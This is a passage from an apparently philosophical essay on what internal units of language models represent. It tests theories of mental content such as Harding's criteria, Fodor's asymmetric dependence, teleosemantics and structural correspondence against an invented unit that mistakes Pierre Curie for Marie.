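|---|---|---|---|
| The model mistook Pierre for Marie | Warsaw | The answer moves away from Warsaw | The unit becomes inactive when the passage adds Pierre's first name |
| The content is "Marie or Pierre" | Paris, if other units distinguish the couple | The model does worse on facts true of both, such as their 1903 Nobel Prize | The unit stays active however clearly the passage identifies Pierre |
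| The tool blurred two units | Paris | Answers about both people may suffer | A separately trained SAE or probe finds two directions, only one of them active here |
| The passage brings Marie to mind | Paris | The model mentions Pierre's wife less often, but still answers "Paris" | Strengthening the unit adds mentions of Marie without changing the subject |

Researchers can't tell from the model's answer alone whether a unit is mistaken, because a later circuit may correct the unit's error and the model may still answer "Paris." The commenter who wrote about mismeasurement also raised this possibility, adding that training selects for the whole network's performance, and not always for each component's. They proposed training small models in which an imperfect detector is the best solution, for instance because the signal is noisy and missing a case is worse than a false alarm. Researchers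 could then examine the internals of a detector known to make mistakes.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the unit is mistaken either. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates two steps in a language model's judgement. The model encodes cues from the text in its internal state, then reads that state out into an answer. Models can encode whether they wrote a text and still fail to report it. Similarly, a model could represent Pierre correctly and answer "Warsaw" because the readout is faulty.

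The hardest distinction is between a regular mistake and a disjunctive content, such as "Marie or Pierre". Suppose a small model answers "Warsaw" for every passage about either Curie. If it also gives Marie's date of birth, cause of death and second Nobel Prize in each case, this is evidence that it mistakes Pierre for Marie. If it describes a man from Warsaw who won two Nobel Prizes and died under a horse-drawn cart, it has merged the two people, and neither "Marie" nor "Marie or Pierre" describes the content well. For this kind of purpose, Williams and colleagues recommend behavioural studies that map unusual cases and patterns of breakdown, which can reveal a mechanism that an overall score would hide.

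### Harding's three criteria

Harding's framework makes claims about error testable through experiments on a network's internal states. It divides the network at a chosen layer into an encoder, which turns an input *s* into a list of activations *h*(*s*) at that layer, and a decoder, which turns *h*(*s*) into an output. Harding defines the network's task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Each input has a true label for some property *Z*. In the Curie case, the task could be to complete passages with the subject's birthplace, the measure could be the probability that the model gives to the right city, and *Z* could be whether the subject is Marie or Pierre.

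Harding treats the whole pattern of activations that a layer produces across the task as the main vehicle of content. A single activation carries information only as part of such a pattern and relative to some way of decoding it, just as a message means nothing without a code.

The Information criterion requires the pattern to carry information about *Z*. Researchers test this with a probe. If the probe's average error on new inputs, measured as cross-entropy loss, is *L* bits, then

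*I*(*Z*, *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *L*.

With equal numbers of passages about Marie and Pierre, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits about which of them a passage describes. A low probe loss means less in a larger network, because the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a property grows with the size of the model, according to a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) cited by Landau and Keren.

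The Use criterion requires the network to use this information for the task. Researchers know the exact arithmetic the decoder performs on the activations, but that arithmetic doesn't show how the decoder extracts information about people. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the decoder. A probe *g* is a plausible stand-in if it predicts *Z* well and meets certain constraints. For example, it might have to be linear, and it should be the smallest probe of its type that predicts *Z* that well.

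An "ablate" intervention *a* changes the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about *Z*:

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*))).

The intervention must also leave the probes' predictions about all other properties almost unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition. Otherwise, an intervention meant to remove information about whether a noun is singular might also scramble the sentence's grammatical structure, and the researcher could attribute the resulting errors to the wrong property.

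Under the criterion in Harding's paper, the network uses the information if ablation makes its output worse "in an expected way". An earlier draft required only that the output get worse. The revised version includes a referee's example in which a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If ablation makes the two equally probable, the model was probably using information about grammatical number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

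The Misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations could in principle be wrong about *Z*. To test for an actual error, Harding introduces a "modify" intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards a chosen set of probabilities *q*:

*D*(*q*, *g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < *D*(*q*, *g*(*h*(*s*))).

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The control condition applies again. A "correct" intervention is a modify intervention in which *q* is the true label. If this intervention improves the output in an expected way, the original state misrepresented the input.

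### The criteria applied to one passage

Suppose the earlier passage about quartz crystals is followed by the words "Curie was born in the city of". The model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.05, and the probes give Marie 0.95 and Pierre 0.05.

The researcher first tests Use on passages that the model completes correctly, as Harding recommends. For a passage about Marie, the probes again give her a probability of 0.95, so their uncertainty is 0.29 bits. Ablation raises this to 1 bit by making Marie and Pierre equally probable. If the probability of "Warsaw" then falls from 0.9 to about 0.5 and that of "Paris" rises to match, the network uses the information to choose a city. Testing Use on the quartz passage would be confusing, because removing false information could improve the answer. Harding recommends looking for misrepresentation among the model's failures.

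Next, the researcher takes a passage about Pierre that the model completes correctly and applies a modify intervention, moving the probes towards Marie. If the explanation is right, the answer should change from "Paris" to "Warsaw".

Finally, the researcher applies a correct intervention to the quartz passage. The true label gives Pierre a probability of 1, so the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives him. Raising this probability from 0.05 to 0.9 reduces the divergence from 4.32 bits to 0.15. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.85, the state misrepresented Pierre as Marie. If the answer is still "Warsaw", the error probably comes from the decoder. The researcher should also check a completion that ought to stay the same, such as the year Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, which is 1903 for both Marie and Pierre.

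These results would be about the layer's whole state. To attribute the error to the unit, the researcher would have to get the same improvement by changing only the layer's strength along the unit's direction.

The experiment also bears on the disjunctive explanation. Suppose the researcher replaces the labels "Marie" and "Pierre" with a single label, "a Curie". The probes now classify the quartz passage correctly, so there is nothing to correct, yet the model still answers "Warsaw". Only the narrower label explains this error and predicts how to repair it. This is a new kind of reason to prefer the narrower label, since "Marie" never had higher precision than "Marie or Pierre". But the reason depends on the task, because both labels would explain the model's behaviour equally well if it only had to give the year of the 1903 prize.

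### Idealisations

Harding describes the framework as an ideal that real experiments can only approximate, so the evidence for a claim about content comes in degrees. No experiment can check every plausible probe. If researchers overlook one way the decoder reads the information, their ablation may leave that information intact, and they may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample. Another option is to set randomly chosen neurons to zero while training a probe, which encourages the probe to find all the ways the layer encodes the information.

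Researchers also can't control for every other property. They have to choose which ones to check, ideally those that figure in rival explanations, and compare the side effects of their intervention with those of random changes of the same size. In the Curie case, they would check gender, but changing Marie to Pierre also changes gender, so the control condition can't strictly hold. One remedy is to use inputs in which the two properties don't occur together, such as passages about the Curies' daughter Irène, a woman scientist born in Paris. If two properties always occur together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the state represents.

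Many layers may also separate the state from the output. Backup mechanisms can cancel the effect of an intervention, and a large change can push the activations outside their usual range and cause strange behaviour. Harding suggests converting each later layer's state directly into a prediction of the next word, so researchers can follow the effect from layer to layer.

A common shortcut is to replace the model's state with one from another input, such as a passage that clearly describes Pierre. Harding objects that this assumes the model represents Pierre correctly in the other passage. The replacement shows what the model would do with the state from that passage, which may differ from what it would do if it had represented the original passage correctly.

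### Objections to the misrepresentation criterion

Two other accounts of representation in language models include criteria close to Information and Use but none for Misrepresentation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein consider such a criterion redundant for studying how a model represents truth. A model that represents claims as true or false can always give a claim the wrong value, and their test of use already involves switching the values. They agree that error must be possible and disagree only about whether it needs a separate criterion.

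Yetman rejects the criterion for a different reason. Suppose a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who uses only highways will do as well with it as with an accurate map, so misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain failure. Harding accepts that errors don't always worsen performance, but intervening to correct the model's state detects only those that do. If no question in the task had different answers for Marie and Pierre, the test would find no misrepresentation even if the model had confused them. A negative result therefore shows only that correcting the state doesn't help with this task.

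Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false. This objection is weaker, because someone who knows that Pierre was born in Paris has a belief whose content could have been false, and we call it knowledge partly because it is true.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that Use is hard to test when the expected effect of a representation is unclear. If a researcher changes a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, the model should clearly become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". The expected effect of acquiring a true belief is less clear, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both perform better but produce different outputs. Similarly, the Curie unit is easy to test on birthplaces, but it is much harder to say in advance which changes to expect in an open conversation.

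Yetman also objects to defining representation relative to a task. Having a map of Toronto should explain how somebody gets from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. An engineer who edits or monitors a model also needs a label that holds beyond the task used to test it. Researchers could partly answer this objection by repeating Harding's tests on many tasks, but the task also determines which outputs count as good. If the task is to give Pierre's birthplace, "Paris" is the better output and the correct intervention improves the model. If the task is to predict what the careless website says, "Warsaw" is better and the same intervention makes the model worse. Harding stipulates the task, and acknowledges that the three criteria do little to explain what gives a state one determinate content.

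## Picking out the right cause: dependence and function

Probabilities alone give no good way to choose which cause of a unit's activity the unit represents, so philosophers have looked for some further fact that singles out one cause. Jerry Fodor proposed that some causal links depend on others, and that a state represents the cause whose link the rest depend on. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and others proposed that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning the job that evolution or learning shaped it to do. Researchers can test parts of both proposals in a neural network, where training takes the place of evolution.

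### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

A fox on a dark night can make somebody think of a dog. Fodor, who set out his theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in *A Theory of Content* (1990), held that foxes have this effect only because dogs have it. If dogs lost the effect, foxes would lose it too, because a fox causes the thought only by being mistaken for a dog. But if people became so good at recognising foxes that foxes lost the effect, dogs would keep it, so the dependence is asymmetric.

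The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theory in roughly this form. A state means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so breaking the link with X would immediately break the other links.

The third condition excludes cases in which one link merely formed before the other. A bell makes Pavlov's dogs salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating isn't a thought about food.

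The second condition deals with the disjunction "dog or fox". If dogs lost their effect, neither animal would cause the state, so the wider link from "dog or fox" depends on the narrower link from dogs. If the wider link failed because foxes lost their effect, dogs would still cause the state. Questions such as "What is a Sheltie?" also fit the theory, since they cause the state only because dogs can.

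Under the first condition, the invented unit can mean Marie Curie only if a law connects her with its activity. But according to the encyclopedia, laws connect properties, and Marie is an individual. The nearest substitute is the property a text has when it is about Marie Curie. This property already involves meaning, though only the meaning that human writers gave their words. The second condition requires that the unit respond to passages about Pierre only because it responds to passages about Marie.

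### Testing dependence in a network

To test this, a researcher would edit the trained network so that passages about Marie no longer activated the unit, changing as little else as possible, and then run the passages about Pierre again. She would also make the opposite edit to a fresh copy of the network. If the unit means Marie, the results should look like this:

| Version of the network | Active on passages about Marie | Active on passages about Pierre |
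|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 | 30 of 50 |
| Response to Marie removed | 0 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| Response to Pierre removed | 90 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

If the unit still responded to Pierre after the first edit, his link would be independent of hers, and the unit wouldn't mean Marie. Training a new network on text that never mentions Marie would instead show whether the response to Pierre developed because of her, but the third condition makes that history irrelevant.

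But she can break a link in more than one way. Suppose the unit responds to "Curie" near words about physics. One edit makes the earlier layers ignore that combination, which stops the response to both people. Another adds an exception for passages with feminine pronouns, which stops only the response to Marie. The first result fits the label, but the second counts against it. Fodor needs a rule for deciding which edit is the smaller change, and the three conditions don't include one.

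### Objections to asymmetric dependence

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa (1994) pointed out that an electrode or a drug can set off a brain state whether or not dogs can. If so, the second condition almost never holds. Networks have the same problem because researchers can steer them by setting a unit's activation by hand, which would work even if no passage had ever activated the unit. Every unit would therefore fail the second condition, so none would mean anything.

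Fodor can reply that his laws apply only to an intact perceiver, which excludes brains with electrodes in them and networks that are being steered. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* observes that "intact" presumably means "functioning properly". If a system functions properly when it does what selection shaped it to do, Fodor's theory becomes a version of the functional theories it was supposed to replace.

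Fodor himself discussed the problem of sensory intermediaries. Suppose Marie affects the network through a single text pattern. If writers began to call her by a new name, she would no longer activate the unit, but the old pattern still would. If the unit stopped responding to the pattern, she would no longer activate it either. Her link to the unit therefore depends on the pattern's link and not the reverse, so the unit means the pattern. In a more realistic case, she affects the network through several patterns, such as "Marie Curie", "Maria Skłodowska" and "the discoverer of polonium". Breaking one pattern's link to the unit leaves her link and those of the other patterns in place, and breaking her link leaves all the patterns' links in place. No link is then fundamental, so the theory gives the unit no meaning.

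Things that a system can't tell apart cause further trouble. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once called both "jade" because nobody could distinguish them. Whatever stopped jadeite from causing the thought of jade would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetric, so the thought can't mean either mineral. It can't mean jade in general either, because its link with jade and its links with the two minerals would all break together. Similarly, if a small model responded identically to Marie and Pierre Curie, its unit could not mean Marie, Pierre or "a Curie", although the last seems the natural label.

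Several philosophers have also charged the theory with circularity. Foxes are supposed to have their effect only because dogs do, and the obvious explanation is that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs. This explanation relies on meaning, but the theory was meant to explain meaning in terms of the dependence. For a network, a researcher could avoid mentioning meaning by saying that the unit responds to the many words that passages about Pierre share with passages about Marie. But the shared words support both links equally, so they don't explain why the link with Pierre depends on the link with Marie and not the reverse. She could add that training strengthened the unit because it helped with passages about Marie, but she would then be relying on the unit's history, as functional theories do.

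### Function and Dretske's learning period

The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on temperature and air pressure. The same tube could serve as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge, and its function determines which it measures. In biology, the usual view is that a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. Teleosemantic theories base a representation's content on functions of this kind.

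Dretske's 1981 version relied on learning. A teacher trains a learner to distinguish real dogs from foxes and stuffed dogs, in good light and with nothing in the way. Once the learner's internal state responds to dogs alone, the learning period is over and the state's content is settled. If a fox later triggers that state, the learner has mistaken the fox for a dog.

Fodor (1984) replied that learning has no clear end, since children go on using words rightly and wrongly for years. His more serious objection was that training doesn't settle what the state represents. Suppose the learner first meets a fox the day after training ends, and the fox sets off the state. It would have done the same the day before, so we could just as well say that the learner acquired a state for "dog or fox", which is correct about the fox. The teacher's intention to teach "dog" can't settle the question, because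 intentions are themselves mental states with content, which is what the theory has to explain.

The first objection is weaker for neural networks, because training stops at a definite step and developers then freeze the weights, though they may resume training later. The second objection applies in full, because a passage about Pierre that activates the unit today would also have activated it at the last step of training. A defender of Dretske can answer that the training algorithm would then have adjusted the weights to make the response less likely, and that this adjustment does not depend on anyone's intentions. But the algorithm makes the adjustment only if the response worsens the model's output by the measure used in training, so other mistakes would go uncorrected.

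Dretske later proposed that a state represents whatever it acquired the function of indicating, but he recognised that this function can be ambiguous. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. This counts as misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured both functions, because the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

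In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature has determinate content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then there is no complete list of nearer causes that its state could represent instead. Barry Loewer (1987) objected that learning stops at death, which completes the list. For a network, the list is complete as soon as developers freeze the weights, so a unit that seems to represent Marie Curie could still represent a long list of text patterns instead.

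### The frog and the pellet

A frog will snap at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural surroundings such things are often flies, but the frog also snaps at air-gun pellets. Its internal state might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing, and the frog is right about the pellet only in the last case.

Fodor argued that selection can't decide between these contents. If flies and small dark things always occurred together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection favours a trait only for the properties that made a difference, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties made a difference. Frogs detected flies by their size, colour and movement, and survived because flies were nutritious.

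Millikan starts with the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system succeeded only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state represents food and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains how this approach excludes nearer causes, such as the pattern of light on the frog's retina. We take it as given that the state occurred and ask what else explained the prey-catching system's success. The light helped only by producing the state, so it is not part of the content.

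Critics object that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific, since the frog also benefited only when the fly carried no disease and no crow was waiting nearby. Paul Pietroski (1992) described colour-blind animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an internal state that occurs in response to red and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would run towards a red flag in the middle of a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state can represent a property that doesn't cause it, since an animal can represent something as food without being able to see that it is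 nutritious.

Karen Neander bases a state's content on the system that produces it. Selection can favour only responses that a system can make, and a frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value. The state therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing, and the frog is right about the pellet. It can still make mistakes, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. Neander thinks this content suits the science of vision, which explains how animals detect visible features before they detect anything else.

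Her theory has more trouble ruling out nearer causes, since the frog's visual system also responds to light. She answers that the system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the reverse, so the state represents the object. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, notes that several critics think this answer fails.

David Papineau tries to make Millikan's contents less specific by considering only what the system that uses a state does on its own. The frog's prey-catching system catches insects, while other organs digest them, so the state that this system uses represents a flying insect. Bergman asks why it doesn't represent a non-poisonous flying insect, since no other part of the frog checks for poison.

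Bergman proposes accepting that the frog's state has no single determinate content, much as vague words have no exact boundaries. He argues that philosophers can't agree on which answer a good theory should give, and that the best explanation is that there is no unique answer. Artiga resists this because it would leave many states in the human brain without determinate contents, which fits badly with cognitive science. He distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. One is between causes at different points on the path to a state, and the other is between properties of one thing, such as being a mosquito and being nutritious. He thinks Millikan's theory removes only the first.

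How much indeterminacy matters to a researcher depends on how often the candidates occur separately. She could usually tolerate uncertainty between "Marie Curie" and "the first person to win two Nobel Prizes", because nearly every text about one is about the other. Uncertainty between Marie and the string "Curie" is more serious, because texts about magnetism can contain the string without being about her.

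### Shea's task functions

In Harding's tests of representation, the researcher chooses the task, but Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a way to identify it from the system's history. A task function is an outcome that a system produces reliably, across a range of inputs and conditions, because natural selection, learning or design stabilised it. An internal state represents something if its correlation with that thing helps explain how the system achieves the outcome.

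Suppose training has given a model the task function of correctly answering where people were born. The unit's correlation with Marie helps explain why "Warsaw" is so often the right answer, because she was born there. Its correlation with a text pattern explains only how the model recognised that the question was about her. If the task function is instead to continue texts as their writers did, the text pattern may explain the model's success just as well. The unit's content therefore depends on which outcome training stabilised.

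### Swampman

On all these functional theories, content depends on history, so two systems that are now exactly alike can differ in content if their histories differ. Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. Neither selection nor learning shaped Swampman's brain, so on these theories its states have no functions and no content. Yet to many people it seems obvious that he would have thoughts.

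We can imagine the same thing happening to a language model. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Every experiment would give the same results on both models, yet only the trained one would have a unit that represents Marie Curie. An ordinary copy of the trained model differs from the randomly generated one because its weights result from the original's training.

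Dretske answered by imagining that a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. He argued that the gauge isn't broken, because nothing ever gave it the function of measuring fuel, though we may want to call it broken. He thought we should distrust our intuition about Swampman in the same way. Millikan and Neander argue that such intuitions are irrelevant to their theories, which are about what content really is. Similarly, a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical structure wouldn't be water, even if everybody called it water.

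Fodor objected that science should classify things by what they can do, and that Swampman's states can do everything Davidson's can. But biologists also classify by history, which is why a failing kidney still counts as a kidney. On Shea's account, Swampman would acquire functions once the results of his actions began to keep him alive or he began to learn from them.

If training history matters, researchers can't establish what a unit represents from a finished model's weights and activations alone. They also need to know what data the model was trained on and what the training rewarded, and companies often keep these details private.

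### Is training a kind of selection?

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss is −log *p*. The training algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. Unlike natural selection, this process involves no reproduction or death. But the encyclopedia's article on teleological theories mentions Justin Garson's proposal (2011) that selection requires only that some things persist while others don't, and several of the theories it surveys count learning as a source of functions.

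Fodor doubted that natural selection could act on anything as fine as the firing of particular neurons, whereas a training algorithm adjusts every weight. Even so, the unit's response to Pierre may be a by-product, like the heart's thumping, and may have survived training only because it was harmless. To show that the unit has a function, the researcher needs evidence that its activity reduced the loss. She could remove the unit from versions of the model saved during training and see whether predictions get worse.

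Because an SAE is trained separately from the model, its training can give a feature a function within the SAE but doesn't show that the corresponding direction has a function in the model.

### Does predicting text select for tracking the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the internal states of a model trained only on text could be about anything outside text. The problem goes back to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more symbols. The paper's final version (2026) gives two conditions under which a state refers to something in the world. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information.

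Language models meet the first condition indirectly. They learn from text written by people who perceive and act in the world, so the text carries information about it. We also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and other people, and we don't conclude that our thoughts are only about books.

It is harder to show that training to predict text meets the second condition. The loss depends only on which token comes next, so training rewards repeating the careless website's mistake about Pierre Curie's birthplace. Neander's reasoning also seems to favour text as the content. A frog responds to objects by responding to light, and the objects matter because it can eat them, whereas the model responds to text and its training rewards only matching text. On Millikan's theory, the later layers use the unit to predict words, so their success depends on the passage continuing as texts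 about Marie usually do, which is again a fact about text.

The argument that a unit represents something in the world is that tracking that thing helps the model predict. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. These inputs have little in common except the bridge. A model that connects them can use what it learned from one description to predict what follows another. Beckmann and Queloz add that if distinguishing this bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge improves prediction, the model will learn to distinguish them.

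They also describe a sceptical reply. Any model that predicts text well will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so even a very specific correlation doesn't show that a state is about the bridge. So, like Yetman, they also require the model to use the feature in a way that explains its success. They accept that training is a form of selection, which allows the feature to have a function and the model to misapply it.

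Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about prediction alone. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they say that it is most likely to be enough in formal domains such as board games. A model that predicts legal moves can develop states that track the positions of the pieces and affect its predictions. Tracking the positions works very well because they determine which moves are legal. Facts about Marie Curie don't determine what people write about her nearly as strictly. Most texts give her birthplace correctly, so tracking the truth and tracking what writers say lead to almost the same loss. Where the two differ, training on prediction favours tracking what writers say.

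Adding pictures or sound doesn't remove the difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns to predict recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. Its data would be far richer than a language model's, but it would still be predicting recordings of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that sensory data are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Robots may be different if their training preserves internal states because those states help the robots act successfully.

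### What fine-tuning adds

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it, training it further to give helpful and accurate answers. If someone asks where Pierre Curie was born, the model is now rewarded for answering "Paris" rather than "Warsaw", whatever the careless website says. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which persist because they help the model give true answers have the function of carrying information about the world. This is their most straightforward argument that language models meet the second condition.

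Using fine-tuning to determine a unit's function raises a problem like that of the frog. The reward often comes from human raters, or from a second model trained on their judgements, and raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A false answer that they accept gets the same reward as a true one. We could therefore say that fine-tuning selects for answers that raters accept, just as we could say that evolution selected frogs for catching small dark things. Following Millikan, a defender can reply that the raters' approval is useful only because the answers they approve are usually true. This reply is more convincing if the raters check their facts, or if a computer can test the answers directly.

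If few of the fine-tuning examples concern the Curies, a unit may also survive fine-tuning simply because the examples didn't alter it. Its function would then still come from predicting text. The argument therefore supports the label "Marie Curie" only if the unit survived partly because it contributes to accurate answers.

Other critics reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of the blog post asks how a language model differs from the controller that keeps an oven at a set temperature, since engineers also tune the controller's internal states so that it behaves successfully. One could reply that the controller does represent temperature, in a very simple way. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they don't claim that a system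 with contentful states has a mind or understands anything.

### When training never contained the contrast

Suppose the training text mentions a small-town mayor only in articles about a local bridge collapse, and never mentions the collapse without the mayor. Let *m* be 1 for passages about the mayor and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be 1 for passages about the collapse and 0 otherwise. Then *m* = *c* on every training passage. A model whose unit computes *m* and an otherwise identical model whose unit computes *c* would make the same predictions and have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. Beckmann and Queloz's account implies the same, because distinguishing the mayor from the collapse would not have improved any prediction.

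The unit may still respond differently to the mayor and the collapse in new passages. If it is active on a report about the bridge that doesn't mention the mayor, and inactive on an account of his wedding, Neander can say that it represents the collapse. The network was never sensitive to the mayor separately, so training can't have selected for that sensitivity. If the unit is active on both passages, her theory doesn't settle which one it represents. Millikan would ask what made the unit useful to later layers. If they used it to predict the mayor's name and office, that favours the mayor, while predicting words such as "girders" and "inquiry" favours the collapse. If they used it for both, the content may be indeterminate.

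Things that were absent from training are easier to rule out. Suppose that after training, another politician with the same name takes office in a different town, and articles about her activate the unit. She played no part in the unit's history, so a functional theory can count these activations as mistakes. Artiga makes the same point about a dragonfly's neurons. Fodor asked why they represent mosquitoes and not "mosquito or pellet". Since no pellets were around during the dragonfly's evolution, Artiga treats this question as part of a general puzzle about why we prefer natural categories to contrived ones. The bridge collapse is harder to rule out because it was present every time the mayor was.

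Biologists can rarely reconstruct a neuron's selection history, but Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure, repeat and alter a language model's training. A researcher with access to the training data could search it for passages that mention the mayor without the collapse, or train two small models, one with such passages and one without. If only the first model learned to treat the mayor separately from the collapse, this would be evidence that the contrast shaped its unit.

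### Working proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a middle case between representing something and merely correlating with it. He calls part of a network a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in all of those tasks but not in at least one other task. Similarly, a colleague can act as your proxy by voting for you at a meeting without doing the rest of your job.

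Boge thinks a concept has to combine with other concepts in new ways and remain open to revision. In an example he takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a dog treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, combining its representation of that animal with a different one in each case. Boge expects slightly altered tasks to expose proxies, because their links to other representations will be missing or mistaken. The invented unit might help a model answer questions about Marie Curie's birthplace, prizes and family, but contribute nothing to a story in which she stays in Warsaw and becomes a schoolteacher. Boge doubts that training a network to minimise a single measure of error can produce the flexibility of concepts.

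Boge's argument is weaker for models trained in several stages with different rewards, though extra rewards don't guarantee flexibility. Beckmann and Queloz could also argue that the bridge feature works in a very wide range of tasks, since it responds across languages and to pictures. Boge can accept this, because on his definition a proxy may match or exceed a human concept in many tasks.

The two approaches can disagree about the same failure. If the unit stays inactive during the story about the schoolteacher, a functional theorist can say that it represents Marie Curie and has made a mistake, while Boge can say that it was only ever a proxy. The training history helps decide between them. If training rewarded the model for tracking people through invented changes to their lives, the unit has failed to perform its function. If nothing in training resembled this, the failure gives some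 reason to doubt the label.

Boge also considers networks that succeed by using features that people have no concept for. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest that the contents of language models may be partly "alien", because training rewards the models for things that no human learner has to do. The Curie unit might track something useful for prediction that overlaps with Marie, Pierre and radioactivity but matches none of them, and then every label on the researcher's list would be wrong.

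## Content from relations between units, and content as the observer's description

According to causal and functional theories, a unit's content depends on what activates the unit or what training shaped it to do. Some philosophers think it depends instead on how the unit relates to other units. They would say that a unit represents Marie Curie because these relations mirror her relations to other people, places and prizes. Others treat content as a description that researchers adopt because it helps them explain and predict what the network does.

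### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city because the distances between points on the paper match the distances between places. Philosophers including Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie have applied this idea to minds. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes a structural correspondence as a way of assigning internal states to outside things so that relations among the states preserve a pattern of relations among the things. The relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to have strong connections, so connection strength corresponds to closeness in space.

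Language models contain similar patterns. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the names of similar colours tend to produce similar activations in models trained only on text. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which the activations for historical events are ordered by date.

Anders Søgaard uses structural correspondence to answer a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate English messages from their statistics alone. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't know what "coconut" means, because it can't connect the word with coconuts. If the right pattern of relations is enough for content, the octopus may not need that connection.

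### Two people with the same pattern of relations

Marie and Pierre Curie married and had two daughters, Irène and Ève. Suppose a network has four units, A to D. One calculation in the network turns A's direction into B's and B's into A's, which could correspond to marriage. Another turns either A's or B's direction into a mixture of C's and D's, which could correspond to having children.

There are 24 ways to assign the four units to the four Curies, and four of them preserve both relations. We can tell from these relations that A is a parent, but not whether A is Marie or Pierre. Adding their shared Nobel Prize doesn't help, because Marie shared it with Pierre just as he shared it with her. Irène later married Frédéric Joliot, shared a Nobel Prize with him and had two children, so the same units fit her family too.

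| Unit | The Curies | The Curies with the parents swapped | The Joliot-Curies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Marie | Pierre | Irène |
| B | Pierre | Marie | Frédéric |
| C | Irène | Irène | Hélène |
| D | Ève | Ève | Pierre, their son |

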